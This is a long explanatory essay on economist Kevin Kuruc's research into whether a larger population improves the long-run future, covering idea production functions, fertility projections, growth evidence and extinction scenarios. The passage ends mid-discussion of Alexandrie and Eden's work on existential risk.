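# Kevin Kuruc on population size, the long-run future and AI that does research

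## The argument that more people mean more progress

Kevin Kuruc is an economist at Middlebury College who studies whether a larger human population makes the long-run future better. He took his doctorate at the University of Texas in 2019, taught at the University of Oklahoma and moved to Middlebury in 2025, according to his Middlebury faculty page, *Kevin Kuruc*. He also held a post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in philosophy and economics. His fields are economic growth, agriculture and the environment. His website adds animal welfare, which he treats as an externality, a cost that market prices leave out. He remains a fellow of the Population Wellbeing Initiative at Texas, where he works with the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso. In a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had helped with the research for their book *After the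 Spike*, which warns against a shrinking world population. His view is more guarded than theirs. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (2024), he concluded that a larger population mainly makes the same history happen sooner.

Kuruc questions a view common among economists, that more people have more ideas and more ideas make everybody richer. The second step depends on ideas being what economists call non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Geruso and Spears give the example of LEDs in an essay on falling birth rates. When researchers in Japan worked out how to make LEDs give bright white light, the whole world could use the method. Geruso and Spears point out that the total stock of knowledge is therefore also the stock per person. If a country's population doubles, it has half as much land per person but still has all of its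 knowledge per person, plus whatever the additional people discover.

Kuruc is mainly concerned with ideas, but Geruso and Spears add a second route from population to progress, through fixed costs. Developing a drug costs much the same whether ten patients need it or ten million, so a bigger market attracts more drugs. They cite Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who studied the baby boomers as they reached middle age and found that a 1 percent larger market led to 4 percent more new drugs.

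### The idea production function

Growth theorists turn the step from people to ideas into an equation, the idea production function, which says how fast knowledge grows, given research effort and the knowledge already found. Kuruc takes his version from the work of Paul Romer and Charles Jones:

Ȧ/A = α (sN)^λ A^(−β)

- A is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital, which serves here as the measure of accumulated knowledge. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate.
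- N is the size of the population and s is the share of it that does research, which makes sN the number of researchers.
- α is the productivity of those researchers.
- λ is the returns to simultaneous research: how much faster ideas arrive when more people do research at the same time. At 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. Below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work, and above 1 they gain from collaborating.
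- β is the strength with which existing knowledge slows further growth.

Because s multiplies N, a small population can make up for its size only so far. Geruso and Spears imagine a world of 1 billion people with half of them engaged in innovation. It would have 500 million innovators, against 1 billion in a world of 10 billion where only a tenth took part. (The equation counts only people as researchers, an assumption that AI systems able to do research would break.)

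Ideas get harder to find if β is above 0, because every rise in A then lowers the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce. If β is 0, as in Romer's 1990 model, the same researchers can sustain the same growth rate forever. Kuruc writes that the dividing line is 1, which does not fit an equation for the growth rate; 1 is the value above which even the absolute gains, Ȧ, shrink as A rises. The discrepancy matters little. He reports that the historical data favour a β above 1, so ideas get harder to find on either reading, and his main result holds for any β.

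Why growth then needs ever more researchers is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Let λ be 1 and β be 2, and hold the number of researchers fixed. By the time A has doubled, A^(−β) has fallen to a quarter of its old value, and the growth rate with it. Restoring the old rate takes four times as many researchers. More generally, for A to grow at a steady rate g, the term (sN)^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the former rises at λn and the latter at βg, which gives

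g = λn/β.

If n is zero, the growth rate of A falls towards zero, although A itself keeps rising slowly. A society can delay this by moving more of its workers into research, which raises s. But s cannot exceed 1, and once it stops rising, n equals the population growth rate.

A shrinking population does worse. Take λ as 1, keep s and α constant and write θ for their product. Adding up the equation over time gives

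A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × (person-years lived since time 0),

where a person-year is one year lived by one person. Knowledge therefore depends on the running total of human life. If 8 billion people shrink in number by 1 percent a year, that total can grow by only about 800 billion person-years more, however long the decline lasts, because each year adds less than the one before. A rises towards a ceiling and stays under it. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, is the source of this worry in its modern form: in standard models, as Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, put it for an Oxford audience, growth "ends entirely" under population decline. A constant population would get slower and slower growth without a ceiling, so the difference between holding steady and shrinking matters a good deal here.

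### How many people the future may hold

Demographers expect the population to decline. In *With a Whimper*, a chapter circulated in 2023, Geruso and Spears followed the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and then assumed that every country would gradually move to the United States' 2020 fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, below the roughly 2.05 needed to replace a generation. They count about 120 billion human births so far. On this path, fewer than 30 billion would follow, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350.

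The exact fertility rate hardly affects the total number of people ever born. If world fertility matched South America's 1.8, 77 percent of all births would already lie in the past; at South Korea's 1.0, 86 percent would. The total depends more on whether fertility stays low, and Geruso and Spears do not claim to know that it will. They cite one forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of below-replacement fertility through to 2300. They also say there is "something silly" about following the curve down to the last couple; their concern is that numbers could get small enough for some other disaster to wipe out the rest. More recent evidence suggests, if anything, that the decline will come sooner. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found no rebound where women's lifetime births had fallen low. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below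 Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reported an analysis that found the world as a whole is probably below replacement already. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reported that the recent decline has come mainly from low- and middle-income countries.

Such numbers matter most to people who hold two philosophical views. One is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in deciding what to do now. Its appeal rests partly on how many future people there could be. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrated this by supposing that 10 billion people are alive at any time for 500 million years. If one stick figure stood for 10 billion lives, drawing them all would take five million figures. On the same scale, the low-fertility path would take three. Longtermists also have reasons to care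 about what happens along the way. Kuruc's Oxford slides mention MacAskill's fear that stagnation would prolong a period of high extinction risk, and Geruso and Spears's fear that a very small humanity would be vulnerable or would produce little of value.

The total view holds that, other things equal, adding a good life makes the world better. On this view the missing births are a loss in themselves, even if they leave nobody who does live worse off. Together with the argument about progress, this makes population size look enormously important, because it affects both how well future people live and how many of them there are. Many people reject the total view. In the Forum debate, one participant held that value depends on the preferences of people who exist, so adding a person is not good in itself. Another objected that doubling the population would also double the number of people living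 with depression, from 280 million. A more familiar objection is that fewer people would be good for the planet. Kuruc (2026) argued in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that those benefits are far smaller than most people believe.

### Seven decades of falling birth rates

Birth rates have been falling long enough for economists to check what followed. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (July 2026), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues found that places with fewer births later did better per worker.

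They compared births per 100 people in 1950 with the growth of GDP per working-age adult between 1970 and 2020 across 107 countries. They left a twenty-year gap because prosperity itself lowers birth rates. Babies born in 1950 reached the labour market only around 1970, so the birth rate comes well before the growth it is supposed to explain. They controlled for each country's income in 1970 and its numbers of younger and older workers. They also compared births in 1940 with wage growth from 1960 to 2020 across 722 US commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work.

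A birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with GDP per working-age adult about 26 percent (23 log points) higher after fifty years. By this estimate, the gap between US and Mexican birth rates in 1950 accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two countries' later growth rates. Total GDP showed no clear relation to birth rates, as if higher output per worker had made up for the smaller number of workers. The table gives the change in log income per worker for a birth rate one percentage point higher, with standard errors in brackets.

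| Comparison | Basic controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, one 50-year period | −0.23 (0.11) | −0.04 (0.12) |
| Countries, two 25-year periods | −0.22 (0.05) | −0.11 (0.06) |
| US commuting zones, one 60-year period | −0.15 (0.04) | −0.07 (0.02) |

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the pattern by labour-saving technology. When young workers are scarce, firms have more reason to automate the tasks that young workers do. In their model, 1 percent more young labour changes GDP by s_L(1 − ε_Lθ/ε_θθ) percent. Here s_L is young workers' share of GDP, ε_Lθ measures how strongly automation lowers what an extra young worker adds, and ε_θθ measures how quickly further automation loses value. If ε_Lθ is larger than ε_θθ, a shortage of young workers raises GDP. The country data fit this explanation reasonably well. Lower birth rates preceded more labour-saving patents, a larger share of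 high-tech exports and TFP that was 15 log points higher after thirty years, when about 10 would have offset the lost labour. The matching TFP estimates for US industries are too noisy to be conclusive.

Acemoglu and colleagues also test the effect of population size, using deaths in the Second World War. Civilian deaths shrank populations without much changing their age structure, whereas military deaths also reduced the share of young people. Countries with more total war deaths later had lower GDP per worker, while those with more military deaths had higher GDP per worker. They infer that the gains come from a scarcity of young workers, not from a smaller population. Their finding is compatible with the older idea that a larger population itself helps.

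Commentators disagree about how far to trust the main result. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, objects that the country estimate nearly vanishes once all the controls are included, which suggests that unmeasured differences between countries might account for the rest. The table supports this objection for countries, but less so for commuting zones. For commuting zones, he objects that talented people moved to cities like Boston and San Francisco after 1970 for reasons unrelated to births in 1940. He also notes that failing to find an effect on total GDP is weak evidence that there is none, and the margin of error allows for a gain or a loss of about a quarter. Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026), in *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, a set of expert comments for German journalists, disagreed about how convincing the historical analysis is and were unsure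 whether the result applies to today's demographic change.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, gives a reason for that doubt. After a century, a population keeps about 40 percent of its size at 1.56 children per woman, but about 3.5 percent at 0.75. The birth rates in the study are at the higher end of that range or well above it, and Jones's result is about sustained decline.

The study may miss the loss that the ideas argument predicts, even if all its estimates are right. If all countries draw on one world stock of knowledge, fewer births in Japan mean fewer inventions for Nigeria as much as for Japan. A comparison between countries cannot detect a slowdown that reaches them all at once. Acemoglu and colleagues include time effects in their equations, which would absorb anything common to all countries in a period, including a worldwide shortage of ideas. The estimates therefore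 show only how a country with fewer young workers fares relative to others, and such a country can still install robots invented elsewhere.

This reply is an inference, and none of the economists named here has made it against the study in this form. Its main premise comes from Geruso and Spears, who wrote before the study appeared that the benefits of new ideas "do not stop at national borders". Smith comes close when he says that a firm can patent a robot in Boston and put it to work in Gary, Indiana, but he is talking about American cities. The reply also makes the argument harder to test. If the effect of population on ideas shows up only at the level of the whole world, there is just one history to test it on, and the case for it has to rely heavily on the model.

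## Does a larger population make each life better?

Working with Maya Eden, an economist at the University of Zurich, Kuruc compared incomes in the same year and found that a somewhat larger population would probably make people richer in the long run. Working alone with nearly the same model, he compared incomes at the same place in the order of all human lives and found that the larger population would leave each life about as good as it would have been anyway.

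### Shared resources and shared ideas

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh two opposed forces. More people have to divide the same land, minerals and fish stocks among them, which was Thomas Malthus's worry. They also have more ideas, which nobody needs to divide. World output in the model is

Y = A × F(N, K, E),

where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and E is natural resources. If N and K double while E stays put, output less than doubles, so income per head falls unless A rises enough to make up for it.

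In the long run, E is the same for any population size. Fossil fuels will have run out or become too dangerous to burn, and other energy sources will have replaced them. Forests and fisheries yield only what grows back each year. The amounts of land and metal do not change.

For ideas, Eden and Kuruc take the idea production function and subtract a term for lost knowledge:

Ȧ/A = αN^λ A^(−β) − δ.

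Here δ is the share of knowledge that people forget or stop using each year. If the population is constant, new ideas eventually only just replace the lost ones. Setting Ȧ to zero gives the level of knowledge at that point, A = (αN^λ/δ)^(1/β). One percent more people therefore means about λ/β percent more knowledge, whatever the rate of loss.

If people save a constant share of their income, one percent more people changes long-run income per head by

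(λ/β − φ_E) / (1 − φ_K) percent,

where φ_E and φ_K are the shares of world income that go to the owners of natural resources and of capital. Eden and Kuruc take their values from earlier studies and World Bank data.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Gain in knowledge from 1 percent more people, λ/β | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Income share of natural resources, φ_E | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Income share of capital, φ_K | 0.3 to 0.4 |
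| Resulting change in income per head, in percent | 0.17 to 0.8 |

Their central values are about 0.3 for λ/β and 0.03 for φ_E. With these values and a capital share of 0.35, a population 10 percent larger would be about 4 percent richer per head.

The resource share is the figure most open to doubt, since it may not stay at today's 3 percent. Eden and Kuruc reply that it has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled and its use of labour and capital grew much faster than its use of resources. The share could still rise if resources became much scarcer and had no good substitutes, but it would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result. They also try a case in which all technical progress makes labour and capital more productive and none makes natural resources go further. The comparison barely changes, to 0.29 against 0.03.

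A larger gap is that they assume humanity uses its resources sustainably. They leave open whether a larger population would find that harder, because more people are harder to coordinate, or easier, because they would be richer and have more ideas about how to do it.

*Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) describes work in which Kuruc and others argue that even climate change is not an exception. Keeping warming below a limit such as 3°C requires emissions per person to fall close to zero by the end of the century, and by then the number of people makes little difference. David Weil, an economist at Brown University, adds that if emissions per person do not fall that fast, a shrinking population would make the resulting disaster much less bad.

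### The order of lives

Income per head in a given year is a poor guide to how well people's lives go if population size also changes how many people live in that year. The economist Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not go back and halve the population in every past year, "for the fear of losing Mozart in the process". Kuruc answers that if every birth has the same small chance of producing a Mozart, halving the population delays his expected arrival but also halves the number of people who live in each year before it. So the number of people expected to live before Mozart is the same with either population.

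The same reasoning works for knowledge in general. If λ is 1 and no knowledge is lost, the production function becomes A^(β−1) Ȧ = θN, where θ is again the product of α and s, both held constant. Adding up both sides over time ties knowledge to the running total of person-years, ∫₀ᵗ N(τ) dτ, which Kuruc calls i. With 10 billion people alive, the 20 billionth person-year comes after two years; with 5 billion, it comes after four. In terms of i, his main result is

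A(i) = (A(0)^β + βθi)^(1/β).

The formula includes neither the date nor the size of the population. Whoever lives the 20 billionth person-year can draw on the same knowledge in both cases, and only the date differs. (If β is 0, the formula is instead A(i) = A(0)e^(θi).) Not everyone has to contribute ideas, as long as the share of people who do stays the same.

In his Oxford slides, Kuruc imagined a planner who wants to get past a low level of technology that lasts 100,000 person-years. That is 1,000 years with 100 people alive at a time, or 200 years with 500. The planner can shorten the period to 200 years only by having five times as many people live in each bad year. He made the same point about real history. Speeding up growth by enlarging the population in the year 1300 would have meant more people living then, and he saw "something perverse about stuffing people into technologically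 immature states".

The November 2024 paper adds an example in which people's lives overlap, as they do in reality. In this example, 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and an invention that improves lives takes a trillion person-years of effort. In History A, 10 billion people live in the first century and 10 billion in the second. In History B, all 20 billion live at once.

| | History A | History B |
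|---|---|---|
| Invention arrives after | 100 years | 50 years |
| Person-years without it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Person-years with it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| People who never have it | 10 billion | 0 |
| People who have it all their lives | 10 billion | 0 |

(Kuruc's own table has the last row's two entries the wrong way round. The figures here follow his text.)

Moving from A to B takes 50 years with the invention from half of humanity and gives them to the other half, so the total does not change. B spreads the benefit evenly, and Kuruc grants that an egalitarian could prefer it for that reason. But that is an argument about fairness, whereas the usual claim is that more people make everybody better off.

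He also grants that people alive today would gain from a baby boom, since more inventions would arrive in their lifetimes. On his accounting, somebody else loses, because they live at an earlier point in the growth of knowledge than they otherwise would have. A real baby boom doesn't move particular people out of the future, though. The exchange is between positions in the sequence of lives, and it balances only if the same number of people ever live either way. Anyone who cares only about people already alive can accept the whole derivation and still want more births.

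### Bigger markets and the share of people in research

The derivation holds the share of researchers constant, and a larger population might raise it. Hardly anyone would look for a cure for a disease with ten sufferers, but a thousand might make it worthwhile. Kuruc tests this with a small model in which each worker either takes a job at wage w or searches for an idea. A searcher succeeds with probability ω and sells the patent at price p, so people switch between the two until w = ωp. A bigger market makes a patent worth more. It also makes workers worth more to the firms that produce the goods, so wages rise in step and searching becomes no more attractive than before. The share of people who search works out as

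s = 1/ε,

where ε measures how readily buyers swap one good for another. If ε is 10, a tenth of the people do research, whatever the size of the population.

This is compatible with the finding that the ageing of the baby boomers led to new drugs for them, because a growing market for one group's medicines can draw researchers away from other work without raising the total amount of research.

Faster population growth, however, does raise the share of people in research in Jones's 1995 model, because a patent pays off over many years and is worth more when the market is expanding. Kuruc sets this effect aside because it does not apply when comparing two stable populations of different sizes. That is fair for the question he asks. But low fertility presents a choice between a stable population and a shrinking one, whose growth rates differ, so his result is less reassuring on this point than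 it might seem.

The share of people doing research might also rise with income, because better-fed and better-educated societies can put more people into it. This changes how fast knowledge grows but does not change the main result. Reaching the income at which the share rises still takes a certain number of person-years, and a larger population only gets through them sooner.

Kuruc presented the argument in June 2024 at the US National Bureau of Economic Research conference *Fertility and Declining Population Growth in High-Income Countries*, where Weil discussed it. In his own paper that December, Weil also doubted that ideas are much of a reason to aim for replacement fertility, but on different grounds. He argues that because ideas cross borders, South Korea will have the same technology in 2075 whether or not its population has shrunk. The world's supply of researchers will also keep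 growing for decades as countries such as China and India educate more of their people. He cites a projection in which world population starts to fall in 2075 while the number of people with secondary schooling is still rising in 2100. He also thinks that if a society wants more scientists, educating more of its existing people is much simpler than producing more people.

Weil is thinking in calendar years, but his second point also matters for Kuruc's result. If schooling spreads because incomes rise, the result doesn't change, for the reason just given. If schooling would spread over time anyway, a smaller population does better, because it takes longer to reach the same number of lives and so has more research per person-year. The same goes for anything else in science that takes a fixed amount of time regardless of population size, such as a drug trial that follows patients for ten years.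 Kuruc concedes in a footnote that time might belong in the equation if experiments "literally take time", but he expects the loss of old knowledge to matter more.

### Duplicated work and lost knowledge

Setting λ to 1 is the most consequential of these assumptions. For a constant population N, with θ now standing for αs^λ, the formula becomes

A(i) = (A(0)^β + βθN^(λ−1) i)^(1/β).

If λ is above 1, the term N^(λ−1) rises with population, so a larger population gives each person-year more knowledge. If λ is below 1, the term falls and each person-year gets less. Economists who fit growth models to data usually choose a value below 1, often 0.75. At 0.75, doubling the population cuts what each person-year adds to A^β by about 16 percent, contrary to the usual conclusion that a larger population gives each person-year more knowledge.

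Kuruc does not rely on this reversal. Much of the evidence for a λ below 1 comes from firms that expand within an economy, or from drawing more researchers out of a fixed pool of people, where the later recruits may be less suited to the work. Neither is good evidence about the effect of doubling the whole population. His Oxford argument for choosing 1 was that any other value has absurd consequences if taken to the limit. If λ is below 1, a given number of people would produce the most ideas by living one at a time, and if it is above 1, by all living in the same year. This shows that no constant λ other than 1 can hold at every scale, but λ could still differ from 1 for a population of 8 billion. He suspects that collaboration matters more in small populations and duplication in large ones. On which matters more now, he writes, "I know of no strong evidence on this question."

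Lost knowledge works in favour of larger populations. With β at 0, λ at 1 and a constant population,

A(i) = A(0) e^(θi) e^(−δt),

where t is the time it takes to reach person-year i. The discoveries made before that point are the same in number, but less time has passed in which to forget them. Take the trillionth person-year from now and a loss of 0.3 percent a year. With 10 billion people alive it comes after 100 years, and forgetting has cost 26 percent of the knowledge. With 20 billion it comes after 50 years, and the cost is 14 percent. Kuruc adds that a busy economy probably forgets less, since more people are using each idea, which would make the advantage of numbers larger still.

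When he combines the two forces with λ at 0.75, faster population growth reduces the knowledge available to each person-year if the loss is 0.1 percent a year, but increases it if the loss is 0.3 percent. He thinks losses much above 0.3 percent a year are implausible because they would cancel half of the growth in TFP. Almost nobody has measured the rate of loss, and most growth models set it to zero, so he concludes that the evidence cannot settle even the direction of the effect.

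His equations show why the sign changes in that range. If β is 0 and the population is constant over time, a larger population helps each person-year when δ exceeds (1 − λ) times the rate at which knowledge would grow without losses. With λ at 0.75, the threshold is a quarter of that rate, or 0.25 percent a year if knowledge would grow by 1 percent a year without losses.

### Income per year and income per life

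Kuruc concludes that population size has no clear effect on the intensive margin, his term for how good given lives are. "Idea-discovery, on its own, is not a reason to prefer larger populations," he writes. This does not contradict his paper with Eden. A larger population can have higher incomes in every year while the life at each place in the order of lives stays as good as it was, because more of those places now fall in the earlier, poorer years.

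Kuruc (2024), in the NBER version of *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, offered a general test for such cases, which is whether a process advances with each year or with each human life. Ideas advance with each life, so speeding up history does not change how much each person gets. Forests and fisheries regrow by the year, so a larger population leaves less for each person. Costs that recur every year, such as keeping someone trained in a rare speciality, are lower per person when more people share them.

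If ideas were exactly neutral by this test, only the resource side of Eden and Kuruc's formula would remain, and at their central values doubling the population would make each life about 3 percent poorer. Weil goes further in a footnote, arguing that slower population growth gives a higher level of technology for any given amount of resources used up. He is responding to the argument, sometimes made, that rapid population growth is necessary to produce resource-saving inventions in time. In Kuruc's baseline, with constant resource use per person, slower and faster growth would give the same level of technology for the same resources used, so Weil's stronger claim presumably needs some duplicated research or some progress that comes with time alone.

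The two papers are harder to reconcile on lost knowledge. Eden and Kuruc's long run exists only if some knowledge is lost, however little. In his solo paper, Kuruc treats the loss as one uncertain correction among several, and he sets β to 0 when working out its effect because β has not mattered so far. But β matters a great deal once knowledge can be lost. If ideas get harder to find, discovery slows while forgetting continues at the same rate, and eventually more knowledge is lost than gained.

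For example, suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 2.5, so that λ/β equals Eden and Kuruc's 0.3. Suppose also that knowledge at first grows by 1 percent a year before losses, and that 0.1 percent is lost each year, the rate at which Kuruc found that larger populations do harm. Doubling a constant population then leaves each person-year with less knowledge at first, by at most about 2 percent. This lasts only for as many person-years as the smaller population lives in about 220 years. After that, each person-year has more knowledge in the larger population, eventually 23 percent more.

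This follows from the equations, but Kuruc does not claim it. It assumes that populations stay constant for centuries, and it depends on a rate of loss that nobody has measured well. Still, it suggests that his neutral result is most reliable for the next few generations and least reliable for the distant ones that longtermists care about most. All of these comparisons also assume that the total number of person-years humanity will ever live is fixed, but Kuruc thinks a larger population would probably raise that total.

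## Does a larger population mean more lives in all?

Even if a larger population leaves each life about as good as before, it can still do good by adding lives, which Kuruc calls the extensive margin. But more people this century may not mean more people over all of history, because if a larger population speeds history up, history may also end sooner. In his paper for the NBER conference, Kuruc compared population growth to speeding up a conveyor belt and wrote that "we must know what's at the end".

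When a larger population does add lives, they are better than average because they come last and draw on the most knowledge. They raise the average over all of history, although nobody's life has improved. On the total view, the additional lives are also a gain in themselves. Kuruc mentions impatience as another reason to want a faster history. Someone who likes good things to happen soon would rather have the same lives take 500,000 years than a million.

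### Six ways for history to end

At the Global Priorities Institute in December 2023, Kuruc considered different endings for his example, in which a low level of technology lasts 100,000 person-years. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in year 500. A population of 100 lives 50,000 person-years by then and never reaches the high level. A population of 500 lives 250,000, the last 150,000 of them at the high level. Kuruc notes that under exogenous extinction, meaning extinction by an outside event, adding 10 percent to the population is worth as much as postponing the asteroid long enough to allow 10 percent more lives.

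Now suppose that the high level of technology brings an invention that soon kills everyone. Extinction is then endogenous, because humanity causes it. Kuruc's example was artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly everything people can do. Both populations now live 100,000 person-years and then die out. The larger one dies out sooner, but the lives are the same in number and quality.

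A murderous individual has the same effect. Suppose a technological breakthrough lets one person build a weapon that kills everybody, and one person in 100,000 is evil enough to do it. On average, about 100,000 more people will then live after the breakthrough, whether they live at the same time or centuries apart.

One ratio explains these results, although Kuruc does not present them this way. If h is the chance of extinction in a given year and N is the population, each person-year carries a risk of h/N. A larger population adds lives only if it lowers that ratio at a given point in the order of lives. An asteroid is as likely to hit 5 billion people as 10 billion, so doubling N halves the ratio. If the risk comes from people who might kill everyone, doubling N doubles the number of such people, so h also doubles and the ratio stays the same.

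Crowding could raise the risk too, for instance by causing ecological collapse. With a constant population N and a constant yearly risk h, humanity can expect N/h person-years. Ten billion people facing a yearly risk of 0.1 percent can expect 10 trillion. Twenty billion could expect about 13 trillion if their risk were 0.15 percent, but only about 7 trillion if it were 0.3 percent. A smaller population therefore means more lives in all only if risk rises more than proportionally with population. Kuruc points out that this is true even if ecologists are right that humanity is close to the planet's limits. He adds that little is known about how strongly population size affects risk.

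Technology can also make people safer, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Kuruc's 2024 paper counts this in favour of a larger population, because more people would develop the safer technology sooner. His earlier talk reached a different answer. In it, the yearly risk is proportional to N × e^(−φA), where N is population size, A is knowledge and φ measures how strongly knowledge reduces danger. Dividing by N gives a risk per person that depends only on knowledge, which in turn depends on how many people have lived before. The chance that humanity survives long enough for a given person to be born is therefore the same for any population size. The two answers differ because the talk assumes that more people mean proportionately more danger and the paper does not. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research organisation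 Forethought, gives some reason to prefer the talk's assumption. Ord writes that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to reduce, and that progress seems to be adding larger risks.

Humanity could also end because people have too few children. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year will live as many person-years in total as a constant population of the same initial size can expect to live if it faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every year. Kuruc therefore treats lasting low fertility as an extinction risk, like the asteroid. In Jones's result, growth ends because nobody is left to have ideas. Unlike most economists, Kuruc would worry more about the extinction than the stagnation.

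The table shows the effect of a larger population in each of these cases, as Kuruc gives it in the 2024 paper with λ = 1.

| What threatens humanity | Lives in all | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid or other outside event | more | better |
| A deadly invention, such as advanced AI | same | same |
| A risk that every person-year carries | same | same |
| Dangers that technology reduces | more | better |
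| Crowding | unclear | unclear |
| Lasting low fertility | more | better |

If the invention is deadly, the case for a larger population weakens as λ rises, meaning as people gain more from doing research together. When researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and a larger population reaches the invention sooner but more people live before it. With λ at 0.75, doubling a constant population adds about 19 percent to the person-years before the invention. If λ is above 1, or if people forget old knowledge quickly, the larger population reaches the invention so much sooner that fewer people ever live.

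### How sure Kuruc is

Nobody knows which of these endings lies ahead. In the talk, Kuruc mixed the asteroid with the endogenous cases and put the expected value of adding a person at

p_exo × u_I,

where p_exo is the probability that humanity's end, whenever it comes, is exogenous, and u_I is the wellbeing of the last person who ever lives. The last person comes into it because an additional birth today moves every later life one place down the order. If the end date is fixed, the additional place appears at the very end. With p_exo at 10 percent, one more person today is worth a tenth of that last life.

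The answer therefore depends heavily on p_exo. Kuruc cites a 2023 forecasting exercise in which generalists with excellent track records put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and specialists put it at 6 percent. Both groups attributed only about 0.004 percentage points to natural causes. He takes this as a sign that endogenous extinction is much more likely than exogenous extinction. But the forecasts cover one century, whereas p_exo covers all of history, so they are compatible with very different values of p_exo. If the specialists' 6 percent were the only human-made risk humanity ever faced, p_exo would be about 94 percent, because humanity would otherwise survive until something exogenous ended it, perhaps the death of the sun. If the same risk recurred every century, p_exo would be below 0.1 percent.

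"I remain confused about all of this!" Kuruc wrote on his 2023 slides, where he also wondered how to count things of value that might outlast humanity, such as the continued evolution of other species. In the 2024 paper he judged a deadly invention and a risk carried by every person-year to be the most likely cases, so his best single guess was that population size only speeds up history. He still concluded that larger populations probably raise the expected number of people who ever live, because that number averages over all the cases and several of the others favour larger populations.

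In the 2025 Forum debate on whether depopulation is bad, Kuruc moved his vote from 50 to 60 percent agreement. Other people voted on the same scale in percentages of disagreement, so this was a clearer yes than a 60 percent probability would be. His main doubt came from work with Loren Fryxell. If it takes 200 billion lives' worth of progress to reach a technology so dangerous that humanity dies out soon after inventing it, adding people today would bring the invention closer and cancel the benefit of having them. He wrote that more people could be harmful, neutral or beneficial depending on the assumptions, and that there was too little evidence to be very confident they are beneficial. His 2026 paper on the environment leaned the same way as his vote, warning that complacency about population decline may be counterproductive.

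His example supports larger populations more than he suggests. On Geruso and Spears's low-fertility path, fewer than 150 billion people would ever be born. Humanity would die out before making the invention, and avoiding depopulation would add more than 50 billion lives. The benefit of a larger population cancels exactly only if both populations last long enough to make the invention.

One commenter in the debate had four objections to the example:

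- There may be no such technology.
- If there is, people may take care never to develop it.
- Its arrival probably depends less on how many people have lived than on institutions, international cooperation and whether AI is under control.
- If 200 billion lives do lead to it, the date at which humanity reaches that number makes no difference to the total.

Kuruc has not replied to these objections in his public comments on the Forum. The last one restates his own conclusion, and p_exo already accounts for the first two. The objection about institutions is more serious, but it could support either side. If the date of the invention has little to do with population size, a larger population means more lives before it, as with the asteroid. But if safeguards take decades to build regardless of population size, a slower history leaves more time to build them.

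### Whether population deserves priority

Even if a larger population is good for the far future, other work may do much more good for the same effort. A report on the Effective Altruism Forum made this case in November 2022, after Kuruc and others had commented on it. Under the report's assumptions of longtermism and the total view, making the whole future population 1 percent larger is worth as much as raising the probability of survival by 1 percent of its current value. Population growth could therefore be as valuable as preventing extinction, but only if the increase lasts.

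The authors doubted that a larger population would mean more lives in all. They thought it more likely than not that within a thousand years people would be able to create digital people, minds that run on computers. Copying such minds would cost far less than raising children, so the number of biological people before then would hardly affect the number of digital people. They thought even a 10 percent chance of this would be enough for their argument, because a digital future could hold so many more people than any other.

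They also expected low fertility to correct itself, because even one group with large families could reverse the decline if enough of its children stayed in the group. A reader replied that one low-fertility group could make the decline permanent if it kept attracting people born into other groups. Geruso and Spears have since found no rebound in countries where fertility fell low, though a few decades is a short time for selection to raise fertility.

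If the population did grow, it would eventually reach a limit set by resources, so faster growth now would only get it there earlier. Kuruc suggested an exception to the authors. A future generation might agree to hold the population at whatever size suited its own members best, and the size of the population at that time could then affect its size from then on. The authors found this plausible but did not examine it closely. They concluded that population growth is good, but that its benefits are orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top causes.

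They also saw better ways to speed up economic growth over the next few centuries, such as moving more people into research. If a deadly invention lies ahead, that advice could be harmful. With λ at 1 and no loss of knowledge, Kuruc's formula puts the person-years left before an invention at knowledge level A_X at

(A_X^β − A(0)^β) / (βθ).

Doubling the share of people who do research doubles θ and so halves the number of person-years before the end, while doubling the population leaves that number unchanged. Ord's Forethought essay has a similar result for progress in general. He imagines that every advance comes a year earlier. If the end date is fixed, humanity swaps a year at today's quality of life for one at the final, higher quality. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses a year, which he compares to skipping a good early track on an album. A larger population avoids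 that loss because the same lives still take place, only closer together. Ord argues that the value of progress depends on what ends humanity, and stresses that he is not arguing against progress.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, are more hopeful about population. (Eden has also written with Kuruc on income and population size.) They address the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 percent of people, because only extinction rules out all later generations. Prioritizing extinction on these grounds assumes that the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would rebuild their numbers.

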